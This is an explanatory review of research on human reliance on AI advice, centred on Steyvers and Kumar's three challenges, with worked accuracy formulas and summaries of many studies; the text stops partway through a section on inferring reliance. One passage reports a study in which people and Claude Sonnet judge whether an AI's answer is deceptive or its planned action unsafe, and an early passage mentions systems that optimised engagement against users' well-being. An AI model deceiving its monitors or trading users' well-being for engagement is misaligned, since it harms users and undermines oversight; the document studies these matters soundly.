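# Steyvers and Kumar's "Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making" and appropriate reliance on AI advice

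## The article and its research agenda

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI gives a prediction, an explanation or both, and a person makes the final decision. For example, a doctor may read a scan alongside a program's diagnosis, or a loan officer may see a computed risk of default before deciding whether to approve credit. Psychologists and computer scientists study when such advice improves decisions and when it makes them worse. Much of the difficulty is in achieving appropriate reliance, which means following the AI's advice when it is right and keeping one's own answer when the advice is wrong.

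*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) is an article by Mark Steyvers and Aakriti Kumar, cognitive scientists at the University of California, Irvine. It is about what is needed for a person with an AI adviser to make better decisions than either would alone. They posted a preprint in 2022. *Perspectives on Psychological Science* published the article online in July 2023 and in print in September 2024, so many citations date it to 2024.

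Steyvers and Kumar limit the article to AI advice on separate problems, where one case has no bearing on the next, and to the accuracy of the resulting decisions. They say that they are not offering a systematic review, and they select findings that bear on three challenges. A table of real-world systems illustrates each challenge. Its clearest example is clinical decision support, software that advises doctors on diagnosis and treatment.

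The first challenge is complementarity, which means a person with AI advice is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. In a clinic, this requires an AI that catches cases doctors may miss.

The second challenge concerns the person's mental model of the AI, meaning their beliefs about what it can do and what will happen if they use it. A doctor with a good mental model knows for which diseases and groups of patients the AI's predictions are reliable.

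The third challenge is how to design the interaction, mainly when advice should appear and what information should come with it. For doctors, the table lists appropriate explanations and tools for exploring the case.

Besides the three challenges, this material has two recurring themes, which are the overlap between human and AI errors and the AI's stated confidence. Error overlap is part of the complementarity challenge, because a person and an AI that fail on the same cases can correct few of each other's errors. Stated confidence is relevant to all three challenges. People can use it to decide when to rely on the AI and to form a mental model of it, and designers can choose whether to display it.

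The table's other two rows are credit assessment and driver assistance. Credit assessment fits the frame well enough because the AI works through more data than a loan officer could, the officer picks out sensitive cases, and the software lets the officer check how changing the application would affect the result. Driver assistance fits badly because its listed benefit is a lighter load on the driver, not a more accurate decision. The driver also has to know when to take over from a system that is already driving, which is closer to supervision than to taking advice.

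### Why a person makes the decision

Steyvers and Kumar wrote in 2023 that AI "cannot independently make decisions that are accurate, acceptable, and fair to humans." They pointed to deployed systems that had spread systemic biases, failed on examples unlike their training data, and optimized for users' engagement to the detriment of their well-being. They attributed these failures to the unsolved problem of specifying a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that reflects human values.

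The part of this argument about accuracy is the most dated. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) note that many algorithms now outperform people, and that some face-recognition systems are close to perfectly accurate under ideal conditions. Steyvers and Kumar anticipated that when the AI is the better judge, a person can improve simply by always following it. They ask why, ethical and legal reasons aside, a person should then take part at all. On grounds of accuracy, a person's involvement is justified only where complementarity is possible.

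Acceptability and fairness are also reasons to keep people involved in decisions, apart from any gain in accuracy. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, argue that people should sign off on consequential decisions because an AI can apply rules consistently and log every step but cannot bear responsibility for harm. This argument holds however accurate the AI becomes. A research programme that measures only accuracy would overlook it, since a doctor might not improve accuracy at all and still be accountable for the result.

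AI systems have also changed. Gonzalez and colleagues describe a range from static tools, whose recommendations a person can take or leave, to teammates that adjust to the person and act with some autonomy. Steyvers and Kumar foresaw part of this when they recommended systems that people could question in ordinary language, but their framework does not cover agents that carry out long tasks. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, point out that such systems increasingly act on a user's behalf across files, applications and the web. They give the example of a programmer who believes a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's ignore list, and who may therefore unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

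The programmer's mistake is a faulty mental model, so the second challenge also applies to agents. The definition of complementarity is harder to apply to them because it presupposes a case with a correct answer, one piece of advice about it, and a person who could have answered unaided. An agent takes many steps, each depending on the last, and the user may never form a separate judgement on any of them.

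### What the laboratory studies leave out

Steyvers and Kumar make three criticisms of the experiments on which their article draws. Many studies use simulated AIs, or "wizard-of-Oz" procedures in which the advice does not come from a working model. The experimenter decides in advance how often the advice is right and how often it agrees with the participant, but real AIs make errors that correlate to some degree with human errors.

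Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right on 80 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 4 percent, and a doctor who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on 96 percent. If the AI tends to misread the same blurred scans as the doctor, so that both are wrong on 12 percent, that doctor would be right on only 88 percent. Experimenters who script an AI's errors without considering which cases people find hard can therefore give participants more room to improve than a real system would.

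Most of the tasks also have low stakes and need little expertise, so it is unclear how far the results extend to health care. The studies are short, and in the extreme case participants make only one choice. In a 2015 experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, people watched an algorithm perform and then decided once whether to delegate to it, without learning how that decision turned out. Such a design can show distaste for algorithms, but researchers need to observe many choices to tell whether people use advice selectively.

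Later work supports the complaint that studies are too short. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in a large meta-analysis of human-AI combinations. The median number of trials was 30. In the typical study, participants had one session with no practice trials and never learned whether their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies gave such feedback in any condition, and three of those ten examined how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial.

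Berger and colleagues compared the performance of a person with AI advice to that of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. On this measure, studies with feedback scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than studies without it, with a 95 percent interval from −0.01 to 0.69. This only suggests that feedback helps, because the interval includes zero and none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally. Some other difference between the two groups of studies could account for the gap.

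The use of simulated AIs is the easiest of the three limits to fix. Kokje and colleagues used advice from FaceNet, a working face-recognition model that was right on 92.5 percent of the face pairs in the experiment. The other two limits remained. Participants were recruited online and earned about £9 an hour, with a bonus for the top tenth, and they judged a few blocks of 40 pairs.

### The agenda that cuts across the challenges

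Steyvers and Kumar call for longer studies because nobody knew in 2023 whether people's mental models of an AI become more accurate over months of use. The rest of their agenda concerns what researchers should measure and build.

Reliance on AI advice mostly cannot be observed directly. When a doctor sees the AI's diagnosis next to the scan and gives the same diagnosis, the agreement may come from the advice or from the scan. Researchers can estimate how much weight the advice carried by fitting a cognitive model, a set of equations for how a person arrives at an answer, to many choices. Steyvers and Kumar hope that such models will also settle the more basic question of whether people form explicit beliefs about an AI's abilities or simply repeat whatever has worked before.

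They want the modelling to run the other way as well, with an AI that infers its user's expertise, workload, goals and beliefs. In an interview, SPIE's *Human-AI collaboration* (2023), Steyvers used the name "machine theory of mind" for this, and "theory of machine" for people's beliefs about AI. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, work through a simple case. At each step $t$ the assistant either gives advice or withholds it. Without advice, the person is right with a probability $p(c_t)$ that depends only on the context $c_t$, which sets how hard the case is. With advice, the person either follows it, and is then certainly right because the model assumes error-free advice, or ignores it and falls back on $p(c_t)$. Writing $q_t$ for the chance that the person follows,

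$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{advice}) = q_t + (1 - q_t)\,p(c_t).$$

Advice therefore adds $q_t\,(1 - p(c_t))$ to accuracy. This is never negative, so withholding advice cannot improve accuracy on any single case. Withholding it can help only over time, if advice on easy cases makes the person less likely to attend to advice on later hard ones. Assuming that advice is error-free keeps the problem simple, but it also excludes overreliance, which is following wrong advice, from the model.

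Other groups have built assistants that adapt to their users. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, reports an experiment with more than 1,000 participants in which reinforcement learning tailored the AI's recommendations to each person and made decisions more accurate. Reinforcement learning is a method that learns from the results of its own choices. Work also continues at UC Irvine, where Steyvers and the computer scientist Padhraic Smyth hold a four-year, $900,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation for a project on "shared understanding" between people and AI. The university announced the grant in *Improving human-AI decision-making* (2025).

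The user's sense of autonomy matters for long-term use. Steyvers and Kumar cite a 2018 study in which Dietvorst and colleagues let people intervene in an algorithm's decisions. The participants liked the algorithm better and were more willing to use it again, although it would have done better without their interventions. A small loss on each decision may be worth accepting if people would otherwise abandon the tool. Lukas Mayer observes in *Please Don't Turn Me Off* that people routinely switch off AI advice, particularly when they did not ask for it.

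Under the last item, people would write the rules that decide which cases go to the AI and which they keep, instead of judging every case themselves. They would give up control over some individual decisions but keep control over the policy. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of human-AI teaming, suggests that people would resist such rules least if the AI were given structured, routine work, since they tend to accept automation there and to resist it where a decision calls for judgement.

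Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, study the same division of cases but have the system's designer make it. Their method uses data to determine when an AI should decide by itself and when it should assist a person. They validated it in an online fact-checking experiment, where participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight and put in less effort when the AI was confident.

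The method needs no structural model of how people decide. This is awkward for Steyvers and Kumar, who had written that computational cognitive modelling must play a critical role in building useful assistants. Such modelling may be unnecessary for deciding who handles which case. The argument for it looks stronger where the aim is to explain why a person ignored good advice, or to predict what the same person would do with a different AI.

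### How later work has used the article

Most later authors cite the article for its general diagnosis or its classification of advice by timing, and few take up the agenda as a whole. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, drew on the timing categories for an experiment with ChatGPT in which 130 participants answered two puzzles, the Monty Hall problem and the bat-and-ball problem. Participants who could answer before seeing any advice averaged 67 percent correct on their final answers, compared with 49 percent for those who had ChatGPT available from the start and 33 percent for those without it. Because ChatGPT's answers in this experiment were always correct, using them more could only help. The result therefore concerns underreliance, the rejection of good advice, and does not show whether the same procedure protects people from bad advice.

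Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, disagree with the article's restriction to accuracy. They want evaluations to cover people's autonomy, the skills they keep or lose, and whether anyone can trace who contributed what to a decision. Steyvers and Kumar would probably not object much, since they write near the end of the article that overall accuracy and speed give only a limited view.

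The most pointed response to the article is *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, a paper by Wang, Ni and colleagues at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They cite the article for the psychological effects that researchers have found, but say the field still lacks systematic theoretical models of the mechanisms behind them. They tried to supply one with a study in which 59 trainee teachers predicted students' grades over 25 trials, seeing an AI's prediction either from the start or only after giving a first answer. The timing had no significant direct effect on error, but Wang and colleagues propose that it works indirectly, through the teachers' confidence in their own decisions and then their trust in the AI.

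The evidence for this is weak. At average levels of agreement between teacher and AI, none of the indirect paths was significant at the usual threshold (p-values from 0.062 to 0.086), and the full chain was significant only when agreement was low. Teachers rated confidence and trust after each trial, and the experimenters manipulated neither, so the order of cause and effect is an assumption of the model.

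*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that complementarity, too, still lacks a clear theoretical basis and that it applies only after the fact. On this account, researchers can establish complementarity once they have scored a set of decisions, but a doctor with one scan and one piece of advice cannot tell whether it is present.

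## When a person and an AI together outperform either alone

Complementarity is a condition on three accuracies, all measured on the same cases: the person's alone ($A_H$), the AI's alone ($A_{AI}$) and the advised person's ($A_{H+AI}$). It holds when

$$A_{H+AI} > \max(A_H, A_{AI}).$$

Many studies report a weaker result, $A_{H+AI} > A_H$, which shows only that the advice helped. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial from 2025, 70 clinicians averaged 75 percent on diagnostic cases with conventional resources. With a customised GPT system, they averaged 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when the clinician did. The clinicians improved, but the AI alone scored 90 percent, so the trial gives no evidence of complementarity.

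*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property of a team on a particular dataset. A team that outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone by a tenth of a point on one set of scans has complementarity on that set, but may not have it on the next. The team can also give an answer that neither the person nor the AI proposed at first, as long as the task offers more than two options.

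### Missing potential and poor reliance

Steyvers and Kumar give two reasons why a person and an AI together may not outperform the better of the two alone. The first is that one may be much more accurate than the other and both err on the same cases, so even perfect use of the advice would gain nothing. The second is that the team could do better, but the person follows the AI on the wrong cases.

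To test whether poor reliance on AI advice is keeping people from outperforming both the AI and themselves working alone, researchers can collect independent answers from the person and the AI, combine them statistically, and compare the result with the decisions people make when they see the advice. If the statistical combination beats both the person and the AI alone but the advised people do not, the problem is how people use the advice. Steyvers and Kumar use the combination only as a diagnostic, since a formula cannot replace the person when a person has to make the decision.

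### A model of two judges

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied the potential benefit of combining human and AI judgments, separately from how people use advice. Participants saw no advice, and an algorithm combined their answers with the AI's afterwards. A human-AI pair had to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of AIs. This test is stricter than the usual comparison with either one alone, because a second opinion usually helps wherever it comes from. If the mixed pair had only beaten one person, adding another person might have brought the same gain.

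Their model assumes that, for each image, the human and the machine each have a hidden score for every possible label, such as "dog" or "oven". The model draws the two scores for a label together from a bivariate normal distribution. The true label's scores have a higher mean than the others, and the larger that difference is for a judge, the better that judge can tell the labels apart. The latent correlation $\rho$ estimates how closely the two judges' hidden scores rise and fall together on the same images.

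The model then turns scores into confidence. Researchers can observe the probability a neural network assigns to every label, but a person reports only one label and a confidence rating of low, medium or high. The model treats the person's label as a noisy choice that favours the label with the highest score, and the rating as a noisy measure of the person's confidence in that choice.

To combine two answers, the algorithm first estimates each judge's ability and the latent correlation from images with known labels. For a new image, it then computes the probability of each label, given the person's label and rating and the network's probabilities.

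The researchers took 1,200 photographs in 16 categories and distorted each at four levels of noise, which made 4,800 images. They collected 28,997 classifications, with confidence ratings, from 145 participants. The machine classifications came from five image-recognition networks (AlexNet, DenseNet161, GoogleNet, ResNet152 and VGG-19), each in four versions with different amounts of training on noisy images.

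The latent correlation was about 0.4 for human-AI pairs, compared with about 0.7 for two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. The errors of a person and a network were therefore more independent than those of two people or two networks. Human-AI pairs were generally more accurate than the other pairs, though a person paired with AlexNet, the weakest of the five networks, did not always beat two people.

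Confidence information improved accuracy considerably on the noisiest images. With labels alone, the human-AI pair was right 63.6 percent of the time. Adding the person's confidence ratings raised accuracy to 68.6 percent, adding the network's probabilities instead raised it to 70.7 percent, and adding both raised it to 72.2 percent. A further correction for errors specific to each label raised it to 74.8 percent. Across all noise levels, machine confidence had about two and a half times the effect of human confidence. Steyvers and colleagues think this is partly because a network gives 16 numbers per image, while a person gives only one coarse rating.

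### How much difference in accuracy a pair can bear

With $L$ possible labels, the accuracy of a pair is

$$A = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi(x)^{L-1}\,\phi(x-r)\,dx,$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard normal variable, and $r$ depends on the judges' abilities and their correlation. With two labels and equal variances the integral simplifies, and normal quantiles are enough. Let $z_H$ and $z_M$ be the quantiles of the human's and the machine's accuracy, so that 75 percent corresponds to 0.67 and 80 percent to 0.84. For the mixed pair,

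$$z_{HM}^2 = \frac{z_H^2 + z_M^2 - 2\rho\, z_H z_M}{1-\rho^2},$$

and for two equally good judges of the same kind,

$$z_{\text{same}} = z\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}.$$

Suppose a person is right 75 percent of the time, and the correlations are 0.62 between two humans, 0.71 between two AIs, and 0.33 between a human and an AI. These values are close to the 2022 model's estimates.

| AI alone | Human-AI correlation | Human and AI | Two AIs | Two humans |
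|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.33 | 82.7% | 81.9% | 77.3% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 90.5% | 91.7% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 0.70 | 80.2% | 81.9% | 77.3% |

The mixed pair is the best of the three pairs when the AI is slightly better than the person, but once the AI reaches 90 percent accuracy, adding a second AI improves accuracy more than adding the person does. A high correlation between the person and the AI also limits what the person adds, even when the two don't differ much in accuracy. At a correlation of 0.70, the person adds only 0.2 points to what the AI achieves alone.

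The 90 percent case also separates the two tests. The mixed pair still beats the AI alone by half a point, so it has complementarity in the ordinary sense, but it loses to two AIs. Rearranging the formula shows why the ordinary test is easier to pass:

$$z_{HM}^2 = z_M^2 + \frac{(z_H - \rho z_M)^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The last term is never negative, so a person whose answers get the right weight cannot make the pair less accurate than the AI alone. The term is zero only when $z_H = \rho z_M$, which for this person happens when the AI is about 98 percent accurate. The gain is already negligible when the AI is 95 percent accurate, at less than a tenth of a percentage point.

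On the stricter test, adding the same person to an AI helps more than adding a second AI only if the AI is less than about 83 percent accurate, and adding the AI to a person helps more than adding a second person only if the AI is more than about 70 percent accurate. If human and AI errors were fully independent, this range would widen to roughly 63 to 95 percent. Steyvers and colleagues found the same pattern with 16 labels, where the human-AI pair outperformed both two people and two AIs only within a fairly narrow band of accuracy differences. They concluded that human judgement can stay useful after an AI has become more accurate than people. That is correct inside the band, but an AI that keeps improving will move outside it unless people's errors become more independent of the AI's.

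### When the AI's quality is unknown

These calculations assume that someone has measured the accuracies and the correlation, but often nobody has. In an afternoon, a scientist can get a language model's predictions for a hundred planned experiments, but she has to run the experiments to find out how accurate the predictions are.

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a person who wants to estimate a quantity $\theta$ and has two noisy signals of it, one their own ($\phi_H$) and one from an AI ($\phi_{AI}$). The person knows how reliable their own signal is and how the two signals relate to each other, but not how closely the AI's signal follows the truth. Byun and Wilder ask when the person can use the AI in a way that is sure to beat ignoring it, at every level of AI quality the person considers possible.

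Such a rule exists if and only if

$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the lowest covariance between the AI's signal and the truth that the person considers possible, and $\gamma$ is the highest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's. The fraction is the share of the variance in the person's signal that is error. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, $\gamma$ is at most zero and any positive $\delta$ is enough. The person can then cautiously move their estimate in the direction of the part of the AI's answer that their own signal does not predict.

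Positively correlated errors make the condition hard to meet. If a fifth of the variance in an expert's signal is error and $\delta$ is 0.5, then $\gamma$ must stay below 0.1. For a better expert, error makes up a smaller fraction of the variance, so the limit on $\gamma$ is even lower. The guarantee is therefore easiest to obtain for people who are poor at the task, which Byun and Wilder describe as a move towards automation.

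They then measured the correlations between human and model errors, using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.22 on forecasts of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments. The 0.96 figure probably overstates how alike people and models are. If two forecasters both give a yes-or-no event a 60 percent chance, both are 40 points too low if it happens and 60 points too high if it doesn't, so their errors are correlated even if they reasoned differently.

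Prompting the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34. The second was the only correlation that a prompt made negative. In that case, the squared error of the cautious combination was about 6 percent lower than that of the best use of the human forecasts alone.

The gains that Steyvers and colleagues found with positively correlated judges don't contradict this, because their 2022 algorithm learned each judge's accuracy from labelled images. Byun and Wilder prove that once the AI's quality is known, any information it adds to the person's own can improve the estimate. They also compare the combination with one unaided person, which is an easier standard than two humans or two AIs. The difficulty they describe comes entirely from not knowing how good the AI is, so a record of past outcomes would reduce it. Berger and colleagues searched the literature and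 found that few experiments give participants this kind of outcome feedback.

### The pooled experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the humans alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues use "synergy" for complementarity, where the combination outperforms both the humans alone and the AI alone, and "augmentation" for the weaker result, where it outperforms the humans alone.

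People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The combination outperformed people by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. On tasks that asked people to choose among fixed options, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.27. On tasks that asked them to create something, it did better by 0.19, but this estimate came from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

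Always following the AI when it was better would have scored zero on this measure, not −0.54, so a lack of potential cannot explain these losses. The 2022 formula also gives the same accuracy whichever party is better, so the asymmetry in the experiments suggests a problem with reliance. A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

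They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. When classifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI again 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, since human and AI errors may also have overlapped less on the birds.

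Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes, fewer than one in ten, came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, which is necessary to detect complementarity. In those experiments, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

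Results were better in studies where people and AI handled separate parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the measures mix speed and creative quality with accuracy. Still, it suggests that having both answer the same question, as AI-assisted decision-making usually does, may be a poor way to combine them.

### Tests with language models

Studies that combine independent answers statistically are much more encouraging. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced the Bayesian model with a logistic regression. It weights each answer in proportion to the judge's confidence, with a learned weight for each judge. They tested it on the noisy images and on BrainBench, where the task is to tell a real neuroscience abstract from one with altered results. The language models were three sizes of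 Llama 2, all slightly better than the human experts.

Adding a human improved every team of machines on both tasks. When Yáñez and colleagues gave every BrainBench answer the same confidence, however, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams without one. Removing confidence did no harm on the image task, which they attribute to the networks' confidence being high almost regardless of the image. They also chose models and test items that kept the difference in performance between humans and machines small, because humans might have had nothing to add to a far better machine.

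*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with lists from five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written medical cases. A diagnosis earned more points the higher it ranked on a list and the more accurate its source had been on other cases. Groups of physicians and models were more accurate than physicians alone or models alone. The models together outperformed 85 percent of the physicians, but when a model missed the correct diagnosis entirely, an individual physician listed it 30 to 38 percent of the time.

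Two studies from 2026 used newer models and a wider range of tasks, and found almost no gain from combining people and AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with people recruited online on questions of knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. The AI was right on 68.9 percent of the test questions and the human majority on 49.9 percent. Choosing between their answers based on confidence raised accuracy to 69.3 percent, a gain of about four questions out of 952. The study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions. Experts might have done better, especially on the graduate-level science questions.

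When the AI leads by 19 points, the 2022 model would predict little gain from combining it with a person. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) avoided such a large gap by choosing tasks on which a screening model scored below 70 percent. Its 3,957 items included judging whether an AI's answer was deceptive or its planned action unsafe. Committees of three people scored 62.5 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 65.3 percent. The committee was right and the model wrong on 12.7 percent of items, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0 percent.

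Human mistakes were also less correlated with AI mistakes (0.41) than Sonnet's mistakes were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60). These figures measure whether two judges are wrong on the same items, so they are not comparable with latent correlations, but the human-AI correlation was also lower than the AI-AI correlation in 2022.

Shi and colleagues could not turn this potential into higher accuracy. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination in hindsight, the average result was 0.3 points below the better party alone, because the confidence scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. A statistical potential for improvement therefore does not guarantee that any available method, human or algorithmic, can achieve it.

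The potential for a person and an AI to outperform either alone was also smaller when people had AI help. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were 20.6 percent accurate, compared with 36.7 percent for unaided raters. The study did not separate the effect of the help from other differences between the conditions, but the drop is large. Estimates of this potential based on independent answers may therefore overstate how much remains once people have seen the AI's advice.

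*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a clear success in a different kind of task, deciding how much stock to order. Participants advised by both a standard optimisation algorithm and a language model scored 0.534 on average. The better of the two alternatives, a person with the algorithm or the language model with the algorithm, scored 0.484. The difference of about 10 percent is very unlikely to be due to chance, although it is an average over only three versions of the problem.

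### Training an AI for the pair

Developers usually train an AI to be as accurate as possible alone. Steyvers and Kumar point to systems that developers train instead for the expected accuracy of the person and the AI together. These two aims can conflict. Under the formula for two labels, if the person is right 75 percent of the time and works with an AI that is also right 75 percent of the time but errs independently, the pair is right 83.0 percent of the time. With the 80 percent AI that has a correlation of 0.33, the pair is right 82.7 percent of the time.

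*ComplLLM* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It fine-tunes a model with complementary information as the objective, so the model learns to point out signals in a text that the decision-maker has not yet used. Byun and Wilder recommend this kind of training after finding that prompts alone seldom made errors independent. An AI trained this way would disagree with its user more often, and Steyvers and Kumar warn that people may see little use in predictions that differ too much from their own.

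## What counts as appropriate reliance on AI advice

An AI that can correct its user's mistakes improves decisions only if the user follows its advice in those cases and not when the advice is wrong. Researchers therefore judge case by case whether reliance is appropriate. A doctor may overrely on one scan by accepting the AI's wrong diagnosis, then underrely on the next by rejecting its correct diagnosis when her own is wrong.

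Researchers disagree about which cases to count. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are You Really Sure?* that a loose measure counts overreliance whenever the final answer matches a wrong AI prediction, even if the person would have made the same mistake unaided. A stricter measure counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The stricter measure is better because we can see advice change an answer only in those cases, but it requires a first answer given without the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, screened 729 search results and kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. Twenty of them used sequential advice, which appears only after the person has given a first answer.

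Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. A doctor who distrusts a program may still follow its advice because she is short of time. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425). Counting how often people follow advice avoids the inaccuracy of self-reports, but it doesn't show whether the advice was right.

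### An example with 100 cases

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions independently.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 58 | 12 |
| Person wrong | 22 | 8 |

The person alone scores 70 and the AI 80. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 92. Advice matters only in the 34 cases where they disagree. Let $a$ be how often the person switches to the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and $b$ how often they switch when only they are right. Their score is then

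$$N = 58 + 22a + 12(1-b).$$

A person who switches to the AI's answer in 80 percent of disagreements, whoever is right, scores 78. A person who switches in 90 percent of the cases where only the AI is right, and in 30 percent of those where only the person is right, scores 86.2. The second person gets about eight more cases right while switching less often, in about 23 cases rather than 27. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the formula reduces to $70 + 10a$, which cannot exceed the AI's 80. Selectivity therefore matters more than the amount of reliance, and in this example complementarity is impossible without it.

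The table also shows why agreement is a poor measure. A person who never looked at the AI's answers would still agree with it on 66 of the 100 questions.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of switching in 46 physicians. The physicians answered dermatology questions, then CORA, a language-model system, showed them an answer with citations, and they could revise their own. They switched to CORA's answer in 64.3 percent of cases where only CORA was right, and kept their own in 64.6 percent of cases where only they were right. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

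The published counts imply that the AI, CORA, was right on 87.5 percent of the same cases on its own. The physicians were selective but still did worse than CORA, because they failed to adopt correct advice in 61 cases and resisted wrong advice in only 31.

### What people believe about an AI

How selectively a person can use advice depends on their mental model of the AI. Steyvers and Kumar distinguish the beliefs people hold before using a particular AI from those they form by using it.

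People's earlier beliefs about AI depend heavily on the task. In hypothetical scenarios, people prefer human judgement when the stakes are high, especially in moral decisions about life and death. Work by Noah Castelo and colleagues (2019) suggests that the preference shifts towards AI when a task seems objective. Jennifer Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to another person's on low-stakes estimates, such as someone's weight from a photograph or how popular a song would become. Researchers call this preference "algorithm appreciation".

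Kelly, Kumar and colleagues measured such beliefs directly in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023). Their 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or a language model, which the researchers had chosen to match the other people's accuracy. Participants without feedback estimated that the AI had answered 3.0 more questions correctly than they had, but that other people had answered only 0.8 more. Participants who saw the real scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even at the end, they rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people. The belief that AI is better at trivia was wrong for those models, which date from early 2023 or before, but would probably be right for current ones, so a mental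 model can become more accurate because the AI has changed.

The best-known finding about beliefs formed by experience is "algorithm aversion". In the 2015 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred to rely on human forecasts, although the algorithm was more accurate. Steyvers and Kumar object that the experiment had people choose only once, without feedback. They add that seeing the algorithm err may have correctly lowered people's opinion of it without showing them that they would have done no better, or even worse, on the same problems.

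But people do face single choices of this kind, for example when a clinic decides whether to install a tool. In the example above, a person who refuses the AI altogether stays at 70, no matter how well they might have used it.

### Inferring switches that nobody sees

Steyvers and Kumar base their more optimistic view largely on an experiment by their own group. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) wanted to measure reliance on concurrent advice, which appears together with the problem. The person gives no answer before seeing the advice, so the researchers have to infer whether the advice changed it.

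Their model first uses trials without AI to estimate each person's ability and each image's difficulty. From these it predicts $\theta$, the probability that a given person would classify a given image correctly unaided. It then assumes that the person keeps an answer that matches the AI's, and otherwise switches to the AI's answer with probability $\alpha$. This gives

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{AI right}) = \theta + (1-\theta)\,\alpha, \qquad P(\text{correct} \mid \text{AI wrong}) = \theta\,(1-\alpha).$$

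If a person working alone would be right on 60 percent of such images, and is right on 90 percent when the AI is right, then $\alpha$ is 0.75. Someone who switched to wrong advice at the same rate would be right on only 15 percent of the images the AI got wrong. The model lets $\alpha$ vary with the person's confidence (three levels), the AI's confidence (four levels) and which of three AIs gives the advice.

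As in the group's study of human-AI pairs, participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories. Each worked with one of three versions of an image-recognition network. Version A was less accurate than people on average, B was about as accurate, and C was more accurate. The network's advice was a grid of the 16 categories, with darker shading for more probable ones. Sixty people received concurrent advice on 192 of 256 images and classified the other 64 alone. Another 75 people received sequential advice on 192 images, which let the researchers observe directly when people switched their answers. Everyone saw the correct answer after every trial.

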